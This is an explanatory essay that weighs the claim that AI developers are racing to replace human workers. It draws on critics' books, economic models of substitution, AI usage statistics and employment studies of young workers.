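# Is the Race to Build Advanced AI a Race to Replace People, and Is It Rational to Take Part?

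## The claim that AI companies are racing to replace people

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and governments increasingly treat the contest as a matter of national power. Definitions of AGI vary, but it is broadly an AI system that can do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do. Some developers aim to go further and build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Critics call this competition a "race to replace". They argue that the companies are building machines to take over human roles, first in work and then in decision-making, and that the people driving the race stand to lose along with everyone else.

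People have worried about machines taking jobs for at least two centuries. The charge against AI companies is that they intend to replace people across the whole economy and are selling that as their product, whereas earlier automation replaced people piecemeal and often as a side effect.

### Aguirre's replacement claim

Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies want AGI in particular because it "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers". He says less general AI might deliver the new medicines and materials that researchers used to cite as their motivation.

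Aguirre goes further than the usual talk of automation, arguing that only AGI could fully replace people who work by thinking and, with robotics, many who work with their hands. Weaker systems can already make workers more productive at tasks they still do, which economists call augmentation. They can also cause displacement, where a machine takes over a person's task or job.

Labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a fraction of them would mean trillions in annual revenue. If wages came to half of the total, an AI industry that captured 4% of them would take in $2 trillion a year. Aguirre argues that an individual will not spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool, but a company will spend that much to replace the individual's labour. This comparison leaves out the tools companies buy for the staff they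 keep, including specialist software that already costs them thousands of dollars per person. Augmentation could be a very large business too, and the size of the world's wage bill does not determine whether developers will build products that augment workers or replace them.

As direct evidence that AI companies aim to replace people, Aguirre cites OpenAI's published definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording supports his point fairly well, since "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a human operator, and "outperforms humans" makes human workers the standard to beat. But the definition only describes an ability, leaving open whether anyone would use the system in place of people and how its cost would compare with a wage. Showing that such systems will replace people requires a further argument about competition.

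Aguirre finds that argument in rivalry between companies and between states. Governments talk in public about economic and scientific leadership and conclude that no major power can afford to fall behind. In private, he believes, military and intelligence leaders spend less time on how to avoid the risks than on how to get the technology first. That last part is his reading of closed meetings, and he offers no record of them. (He also thinks the winner could not control what it had built, which would make the prize worthless.)

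### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, put the charge in political form in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026). The preamble describes a choice between two paths. One is "a race to replace", in which machines take over from people as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles", while power gathers in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". On the other, people keep control of trustworthy AI tools that extend human abilities. This charge is wider than Aguirre's, covering roles that are often unpaid, such as companionship, as well as decision-making.

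*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), describes a coalition that wrote the Declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Tina Nguyen reported on the gathering for The Verge, in an article that the Institute for Family Studies excerpted as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). About 90 political, community and thought leaders met at a Marriott hotel, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, whereas the Declaration is dated 26–28 January. According to AI Chief, a website that summarised The Verge's reporting, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. The organisers had chosen the guests, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion.

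Still, the range of backers is unusually wide. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, more than 900 other people and 313 organisations. Hardin says the backers include teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders and progressive campaigners. The website also reports a poll in which a majority of likely US voters preferred human control to speed.

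Hardin describes a coalition that runs from faith groups and conservative media to unions, progressive advocates and "AI thought leaders", but mentions no company that builds AI. Yet one prominent signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, runs Microsoft's AI division, which entered the race for superintelligence in November 2025, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A developer might sincerely want everyone to hold back and keep racing until they do. It might also sign because signing doesn't require it to give anything up.

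Signing doesn't show that the 900 signatories believe the replacement claim. They agree with the "spirit" of 33 principles, but the "race to replace" passage is in the preamble, which bears only the institute's name. None of the principles forbids employers to replace staff with AI. The closest ones require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, let people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and would prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

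The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, apparently thought work needed more attention. In a supplementary statement, it asked for technology that does not displace workers and for workers to have a say in how companies develop and deploy it. It also said that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. This is in some tension with the preamble, because AI is less likely to replace workers if it cannot do their jobs.

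### Lovely's *Obsolete* and its critics

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the case at book length in *Obsolete* (2026). In an excerpt published in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he proposes that people think of AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than as a new kind of brain. Lovely argues that owners have for centuries replaced some labour with capital, as when tractors replaced scythes, but they still needed people, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that supplied labour would remove that limit and let owners turn money directly into work. Lovely calls the effort to build it the "Obsoleting Project".

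Lovely relies on the same OpenAI definition as Aguirre, but the two disagree about how open the industry is. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book for Jacobin, Christopher Webb credits Lovely with showing how candid the companies have been about doing away with human labour, while Aguirre says most of them avoid the subject in public. One company's definition is weak evidence for either view of the whole industry.

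Aguirre and Lovely differ more seriously over who loses. Aguirre thinks that companies and states are pursuing a power they could not hold. Lovely expects the developers, the owners of capital, the bosses and the richest nations to win, and calls the project an "inequality engine". If Lovely is right, the race may be unjust and still be rational for those who run it.

Webb likes the book, though he notes that it treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy and not from the workers' point of view. He gives the example of a friend, a software engineer who now dreads the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model.) The friend still has his job, but he has lost his standing as the person who knows the answer and feels interchangeable.

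A sharper objection comes from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in a short note that mentioned the book before it came out. The note describes Lovely as one kind of prophet and those who urge people to welcome the machines as the other, and it rejects the choice between humans and machines as misleading. It argues that AI is already in wide use and that its meaning will depend on the uses people design. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks replacement is inevitable, but Lovely thinks people can stop the project and calls on them to do so. The note also doesn't address competition. Employers may each design their own use of AI and together produce a labour market that none of them intended.

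Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance, raised a different doubt when he interviewed Lovely in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. He was not persuaded that AI produces labour itself, and would say instead that it produces cognition. The distinction matters if jobs require much besides cognition, such as physical skill or a person who can be held responsible.

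### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out formally. Put together from their work, it has five premises, the last of which also draws the conclusion:

1. Developers aim to build a system that can do what people do.
2. Competition will make others use that system in people's place.
3. The replacement extends from work to decisions.
4. Those who race lose by it too.
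5. So racing is irrational, or wrong, or both.

Each of the three claims could be false on its own. The first is false if developers want something less than AGI, or if they want AGI but cannot build it, as the linguist Emily Bender and other sceptics maintain. Even if they do build it, the second could be false, because a person working with the machine might do better than the machine alone, or because customers or the law might insist on a person. The third concerns delegation, which means letting a machine's decision take effect without a person judging the matter. It could be false because a firm might automate its accounts and still leave every decision about spending to its managers.

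Lovely's own list of winners is evidence against the critics' fourth premise. So is the position that Lovely calls accelerationist, whose adherents accept that AGI is possible and want it quickly. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argues that delay will cause the deaths of people whom medical breakthroughs would have saved, a claim that Webb finds dubious. The fifth premise follows less directly from the other four than it seems to, because a race can leave every runner worse off even though a runner who drops out alone would be worse off still. Whether taking part is "wrong" is a separate question, since people can rationally do things that they ought not to do.

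### Who takes part, and what they want

A participant, in what follows, is anyone whose choices drive the race or who works inside it. People who merely live through it are not participants, however much it affects them. The kinds of participant want different things:

- Developers want profit. Aguirre adds that they want to control who gets AGI and how it is used, and that they think of themselves as responsible stewards of that power.
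- Investors want a return, and a general system offers them every sector of the economy at once.
- States want growth, scientific leadership and military advantage, and they fear a rival getting there first.
- Employers want lower costs and do not want competitors to undercut them. They need have no interest in AGI as such.
- Employees want pay, security and some standing in their work. Those inside the AI companies often have other motives too. Aguirre recalls a research field that ran on curiosity and hopes of doing good, and says that its researchers are no longer in charge.

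These parties also differ in how easily they can leave the race. An investor can quickly sell their shares, but a state that stops building AGI still has to deal with the states that continue.

### Two bakeries

The rest of the argument uses a few terms from economics and game theory, which can all be explained with an example of two bakeries on a village street. Each bakery has $3,000 a week left after paying for flour, power and rent. It pays $2,000 of this to its staff as wages, and the owner keeps $1,000 as profit. The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work, which here is two thirds. Economists usually measure it for a whole country. If a machine took over half the baking and income stayed the same, wages might fall to $1,000 and the labour share to one third, with the rest going to the owners of the bakery and the machine.

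Compute is the computing capacity that an AI developer uses to train and run its systems. A developer that is short of compute struggles to build a stronger system and to serve more customers.

Both bakeries close on Sundays. The owners now consider opening, which would cost $150 a week in extra wages. The village eats the same amount of bread whatever they do, so a bakery that opens alone simply takes trade from the other, worth $350 in profit. One bakery's weekly profit then looks like this:

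| | The other stays closed | The other opens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | $1,000 | $650 |
| Open | $1,200 | $850 |

Opening pays $200 more in either column, so it is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The other owner faces the same figures, so both open and get $850 each instead of the $1,000 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's dominant strategy leads to a result that all of them like less than mutual restraint. Opening is individually rational because it is best for one owner given what the other does, but it is not collectively rational because another joint choice would leave both better off. A promise to stay closed would not help much by itself, because each owner would gain by breaking it.

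The delivery van wakes the neighbours at five on Sunday morning. Their lost sleep is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the person making the choice. Neither owner pays for it, so neither has a financial reason to consider it.

But some villagers like fresh bread on a Sunday. If they count as parties, closing both shops no longer leaves everyone better off, so the conclusion that opening is collectively irrational no longer holds. That conclusion also depends on the figures. If Sunday opening had brought each bakery new business worth more than the $150 shift, the owners would have faced no dilemma, and both would have been right to open.

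## What it means for a machine to substitute for a person

A machine substitutes for a person when it does a task in the person's place, so that the same result takes less human work. If a bakery buys a mixer and then bakes the same bread with ten fewer hours of labour a week, the mixer has substituted for ten hours of a baker's time. An oven that lets the baker make better bread in the same hours augments the baker instead. A machine can substitute for part of someone's work without anyone losing a job. People who agree about what a machine can do often disagree about whether its result is the same as a person's, and therefore about whether it is a substitute.

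### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2.

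A common production function, which is a formula for how much a firm gets out of its inputs, has this number built in:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where σ = 1/(1 − r)

Y is output, K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of human labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much machinery counts in production, and r, which is at most 1, sets how interchangeable machinery and labour are.

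- When σ is 0, the firm needs machines and people in fixed proportions. A second bus is no use without a second driver, however cheap buses become.
- When σ is 1, firms shift towards machines exactly in step with prices, so the split of spending between machines and people stays the same.
- When σ is infinite, the two are perfect substitutes. The firm buys whichever costs less per unit of output and none of the other.

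In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) give live translation software at public events as an example of σ above 1, and an anaesthetist and the equipment that monitors the patient as an example of σ below 1. They also work through an example with equal weights, in which a firm produces 10 reports with 10 units of technology and 10 of labour, and then gets technology that is twice as effective. The table extends this second example to other values of σ. It assumes that each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so labour starts with half the income.

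| σ | Reports after the upgrade | Labour share after the upgrade | Reports if all the people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 67% | 0 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 36% | 8.4 |
| Infinite | 15 | 33% | 10 |

The firm can produce without people only if σ is above 1. In that range, better machines reduce labour's share, but total pay can still rise because there is more output to share. With σ at 5, for example, the upgrade cuts labour's share from 50% to 36% but raises its total pay slightly, from 5 reports' worth to 5.4. The workers gain nothing from the upgrade only if the machines are perfect substitutes for them.

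### Why a perfect substitute caps the wage

Suppose a person checks ten insurance claims an hour and a machine checks them equally well for $3 each. No employer who can rent the machine will pay the person more than $30 an hour for this task, but a checker who accepts $25 is cheaper than the machine and keeps the work. If the machine's price falls to 50 cents a claim, the most an employer will pay falls to $5 an hour, however long the person trained. Someone who can earn $20 an hour elsewhere will leave, so the machine's price limits pay for the task, not the person's income.

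AI could lower such caps substantially. Skilled people can charge a premium because they are in limited supply, but a firm can copy a skilled AI for the cost of the compute, as Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence*. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay for any task whose results firms can measure to fall towards the cost of compute, however prestigious the work. Their forecast is about tasks for which AI is a near-perfect substitute, and AI may not be one for whole jobs.

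### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The formula above treats labour as a single lump, but firms automate particular tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, therefore treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or to machines. Automation has several effects in this model:

1. Machines take over some tasks, which displaces the people who did them and reduces the demand for labour.
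2. Output becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that remain.
3. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, and in their model it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

The net result depends on the size of each effect, and the model does not guarantee that they balance. New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and AGI would put that in doubt.

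### A job with nine of its ten tasks automated

In a hypothetical office of ten lawyers, each handles one case a week, and each case consists of ten four-hour tasks. Software now does nine of the ten tasks in each case, including the research and the drafting, and leaves only the client's strategy to the lawyer.

The remaining task may become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest, so one bad part can spoil the whole, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker whose other tasks are automated spends the freed time on what is left. Each lawyer could now spend 40 hours on strategy instead of four. If the quality of strategy rose in proportion to the hours, and the software matched the lawyers on the other nine tasks, the service would be ten times as good. It would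 still be better than before if the software did each of the nine tasks only 78% as well as a lawyer. These figures overstate the gain, since the fortieth hour of thinking about a case is surely worth less than the fourth. But if clients want the better service and will pay for it, all ten lawyers can keep their jobs at higher pay.

Now suppose that more than four hours of strategy adds nothing to a case. Each lawyer can then handle ten cases a week. If the office still gets only ten cases a week, it needs one lawyer, and the other nine lose their jobs. It would need a hundred cases a week to keep all ten. Lower fees might bring in more wills and contracts, but they are unlikely to make people divorce ten times as often.

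The share of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to what happens to the job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that when 90% of a job is automated, everyone ends up doing the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is possible, but the job might shrink instead. A lot depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating the simpler tasks leaves work that demands more expertise, which raises wages but shuts out less expert workers. They argue that when the hardest tasks are automated, more people can do the job and its pay tends to fall. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the order of the tasks also matters, because the gains from automation depend on how the automated steps fit together in a workflow.

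The last task is also the one that an employer has most reason to automate. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm whose worker has 19 other tasks still needs the worker, while the firm that automates a worker's only remaining task saves the entire wage. This is why Imas worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. The lawyers in the first case may also lose their gains, because their higher pay makes a machine that does strategy more profitable.

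### Able to do the work, used for it, or holding the role

Arguments about replacement often fail to distinguish between claims that a machine *can* do some work, that somebody *uses* it for that work, and that it *holds the role*. A machine holds a role when it, and no person, fills the whole position, including any decisions and responsibility that go with it.

An AI system may be able to do a task and still not be given it. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or AI system has the lowest cost after counting the risks. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract for $40 and an AI system does it for $5, but the system misses a clause once in a thousand contracts and each miss costs $50,000. Those misses raise the system's average cost to $55 a contract, so the lawyer is cheaper if the lawyer's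 own mistakes cost less than $15 a contract on average. Without a rule that keeps people involved, the whole task in their model goes to the cheapest candidate, so a small fall in the AI system's error rate could move all of the work to it at once.

A machine can harm workers before anybody uses it. An employer who could buy the machine can bargain harder over pay. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, adds that work can become less meaningful to people who know a machine could do it. In Gans's model, a developer may even profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less valuable. The software engineer in Webb's review of *Obsolete* seems to have been harmed already, because he feels interchangeable even though he still has his job.

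Using a machine also doesn't determine who holds the role. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a firm can protect a senior job and still eliminate the junior job whose holder used to do the automated task. A hospital might keep its consultant radiologist and stop hiring the trainees who made the first readings, in which case machines would have displaced people without any machine becoming a radiologist.

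### Some hard cases

A calculator is a near-perfect substitute for doing sums by hand, but accountants who use one keep their jobs because sums are a small part of accountancy. The people once called "computers" lost their jobs to machines because calculation was their whole job.

Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet people still play professionally. Programs are more than a substitute for a person at finding the best move, and players use them to train, but they are hardly a substitute in a professional match, because spectators pay to watch two people compete.

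Translation is harder to classify because the same system can replace some people and help others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, judged that AI was already good enough to replace many human translators of written text where style matters little. But machine translation also lets sellers do business in languages they don't speak, and the paper cites a study in which it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%.

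If a doctor who used to spend ten minutes reading a scan now spends two minutes checking and signing an AI system's report, the machine has substituted for eight minutes of work and the doctor keeps the role. If the doctor signs without looking, the hospital has delegated the decision to the machine, even if the form records it as the doctor's. The signature may still have value, since somebody has to be liable. Catalini and colleagues expect checking and taking responsibility to become the scarce human contribution as machines do more of the work. But they warn that people learn to check by doing routine work, so a hospital that automates the trainees' readings may later run short of competent checkers.

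A therapist whose clients value talking to another person is in some ways like the chess player. A machine could produce the same words without producing the same result, because the client wants a human being to understand them. Another client may just want to sleep better and not care who or what helps. Both might buy identical sessions from the same therapist, but a machine would be a close substitute only for the second. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* names counsellors and companions among the roles at risk in its "race to replace" passage. How far the passage is right depends partly on how many people are like the second client.

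### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

If some machines substitute for people and others augment them, developers can choose which to build. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that this goal of imitation has steered AI towards substitution.

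A machine that copies what people already do competes with them, so they lose bargaining power at work and, in time, in politics, whereas a machine that does what people cannot do makes them more productive and leaves them indispensable. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but the people who depended on that sharing would have little power to stop the owners of the machines from ending it. This is the "Turing Trap," in which those without power cannot improve their position.

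Brynjolfsson thinks that three groups have too much reason to favour machines that replace people. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person's performance proves that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and wages are usually their largest cost. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

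He also thinks that imitation wastes much of AI's potential. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and bloodletting, but no modern medicine. The example is persuasive about machines that only repeat existing tasks, but less so about AGI, which could presumably also invent new goods.

Agrawal and colleagues object that the same technology can automate one worker's job and augment other workers. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps substituted for that knowledge, and taxi drivers' wages fell, but they also let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

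Their argument rests on a simple model. A job has two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do. Suppose one worker in three has the skill and earns up to $100 a shift doing both tasks, while the others earn $60 elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task, so every worker can spend the whole shift on the easy task and produce twice as much, worth $200. Splitting the job between worker and machine wastes 30% of this, and the AI costs 40% of what remains, which leaves $84 for each worker. Most workers gain $24, and a skilled worker who earned the full $100 loses $16. If everyone had the skill to begin with, everyone could lose, which would be the Turing Trap.

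This is a good reply to the idea that developers can protect workers just by avoiding imitation. Technology is not inherently automating or augmenting, and Agrawal and colleagues note that computers and the internet widened inequality even though they did things no person could do. But they leave open whether the owners of the AI would have enough market power to keep the gains. The reply also depends on people having another task to do. Uber's drivers gained from digital maps because they could drive, and self-driving cars would take over that task too.

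*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) continues Brynjolfsson's side of the argument. It proposes benchmarks that score how well people and AI perform together, intended to shift developers' incentives towards augmentation.

### When "AGI is substitution" is true by definition

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer whom Brynjolfsson quotes, held that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that most paid tasks "could be automated". This is true and close to a definition, but it is about ability. "AGI is substitution" is true by definition only if AGI means a system that can do every task in a job, with results as good to the customer as a person's, even when the customer cares who did the work. "Substitution" must also mean only that the machine could take the person's place, whether or not anyone has put it there.

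The definitions in use are weaker than that. OpenAI's covers "most" economically valuable work, which could leave the tenth task in many jobs to people. Imas, Koh and Legg define "minimal AGI" as a system that at least matches the average person working alone, in competence and ability to coordinate, without beating the best person at every task. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Their measure of competence gives heavy weight to weak spots, so each scores 1.8 alone, but the two score 5 as a team. An AI system that scored 3 at both tasks would outperform either of them alone but not the pair. A firm that already employs both would have little reason to replace them unless the AI was much cheaper.

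Even on the strongest definition, the critics still have to show that developers are building such a system and that it will cost less than people once errors and liability are included. They also have to show that employers will use it to cut staff rather than keep them and produce more. New tasks would not help workers if AGI could do those too, but that alone does not determine wages, which Restrepo has modelled separately for an economy after AGI. And a machine that did all of a manager's work would hold the manager's role only if somebody let its decisions stand.

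## Whether AI is in fact being built and used to replace people

Some developers say they want to automate all work, while others say they want to help people do theirs. So far, employers seem to have used AI mainly to do parts of jobs. The clearest sign of replacement is that companies are hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well, but economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

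### What developers say they are building

Mechanize is the clearest case of a company building AI to replace people. Three former researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, founded it in 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy". It builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise a job's tasks and are scored on them. In the launch announcement, the founders put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, their estimate of everything the world's workers earn. They thus openly described wages as their market, an aim that Aguirre had to infer for other AI companies.

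OpenAI is less direct. In its 2018 charter, the source of the AGI definition that Aguirre and Lovely quote, OpenAI promises AGI that "benefits all of humanity" but does not say what people would do once AGI outperforms them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a system could work alongside OpenAI's human researchers, at least at first, but it could also speed up the development of systems that do other people's jobs.

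Other developers say they want to help people. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that others in the industry want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", whereas Meta would give it to individuals to pursue their own goals. He did not name these rivals, and he had an interest in making them look bad. The two aims can also overlap, because an employer's goal may be to employ fewer people.

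Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This was a forecast and a warning, not a statement of Anthropic's aim. But a company that sells a product it expects to have this effect has at least accepted the risk.

These statements support the critics' first premise, that developers aim to build systems that can do what people do. They give much less support to the second, because companies other than Mechanize mostly sell a general ability and let customers decide whether to keep their staff.

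### How people use Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's Economic Index has the most detailed figures on whether people work with AI or hand work over to it. Claude itself matches each conversation in a sample to a task in a US government catalogue of occupations, and classifies it as augmentation or automation. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback, and as automation if the user gives Claude a task and Claude does it with little further involvement from them.

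On Claude.ai, the chat service, augmentation and automation are nearly level. In November 2025 Anthropic classified 52% of conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation, whereas in its previous report automation was slightly ahead, by 49% to 47%. Augmentation then rose to 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land's coverage of Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026). These figures don't show a steady shift towards automation, although Anthropic also changed the product over this period, for example by letting Claude create files.

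Many businesses connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API), so that tasks arrive without anyone typing them into a chat window. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of this business use followed automation patterns. The figure partly reflects how an API works, since a program that submits a thousand invoices usually has no back-and-forth with Claude about them. The automated share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it does not show that businesses had put people back into the process.

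In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a roughly comparable study published by OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something such as a draft or code, and 11% did neither. Among messages about work, requests to produce something rose to 56%. This category differs from Anthropic's automation category because a user who asks for a draft may then spend an hour rewriting it.

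None of these figures measures employment. Suppose an accountant asks Claude to reformat a spreadsheet and spends the saved half hour with a client. The conversation counts as automation, but the accountant is still employed. Suppose also that a copywriter goes back and forth with Claude over every advertisement and finishes in half the time. Those conversations count as augmentation, but if the agency has no more advertisements to write, it needs half as many copywriters. The classification is based only on the conversation, while the effect on employment depends on the other tasks in the job and on how much more of the product customers want.

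The automated share of conversations can also fall while the number of automated conversations grows. If the total number of conversations doubled while the automated share fell from 49% to 45%, there would be 90 automated conversations for every 49 before.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it could not see how Claude affects people's work outside their sessions. It began surveying users in April 2026 and reported the first results in its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), which also introduced a classifier for what each conversation produces. Researchers still need employment records to find out whether anyone loses work.

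### Young workers in the United States

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other firms. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

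Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no evidence of widespread displacement, and these figures count against the claim that AI is already destroying jobs across the American economy.

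Young workers are missing mostly because firms did not hire them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms were replacing their junior staff with AI, more of them should have been leaving. In the terms used here, this looks like substitution with little displacement, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job.

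The economists also use Anthropic's figures to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly collaborate with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Occupations with more collaborative use showed no such decline, and had slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why a general slump in office jobs would vary with how people use a chatbot. But the evidence depends on one company's usage data and on Claude's classification of its own conversations.

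Several other things happened at about the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners, and the pandemic had disrupted their education. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, after the economists adjust for some of these factors. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018.

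| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the pattern, partly because the jobs they affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of jobs' sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Over-hiring by technology firms doesn't explain much either, since the pattern hardly changes when those firms or computer occupations are excluded.

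A broader version of the over-hiring explanation fits the data better. Exposed occupations in general boomed during the pandemic. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since, so a little under half of the fall reversed the boom. But they were back at their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterward, which a simple return to normal would not predict.

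Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap. After all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gap at all. If something other than AI has gone wrong in the market for graduates, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. The study does not show which explanation is right.

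The comparison with national data is more worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs, so the 19% figure probably overstates what has happened to young Americans as a whole. Government administrative records do show a similar pattern by age and industry.

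The headline estimate has also changed since the previous version. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The new estimate of 19% does not include this adjustment. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that estimates with the adjustment still show a relative decline but have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, given the age pattern and the link with automated use, but nobody can yet say how much.

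### France, Canada and Sweden

A study for the French central bank, *Generative AI* (October 2026) by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern by combining administrative hiring records with a survey of how firms use AI. The trade publication Le Monde Informatique reported the figures in *IA générative*. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and economic analysts, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The decline in exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

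Young people in France are also leaving permanent jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. This makes the fall in hiring harder to interpret. A firm that normally replaces 20 people a year will hire only 15 if five of them stay, and it will employ as many people as before. Workers may be staying because there are few openings elsewhere, and either AI or a weak economy could have started that shortage.

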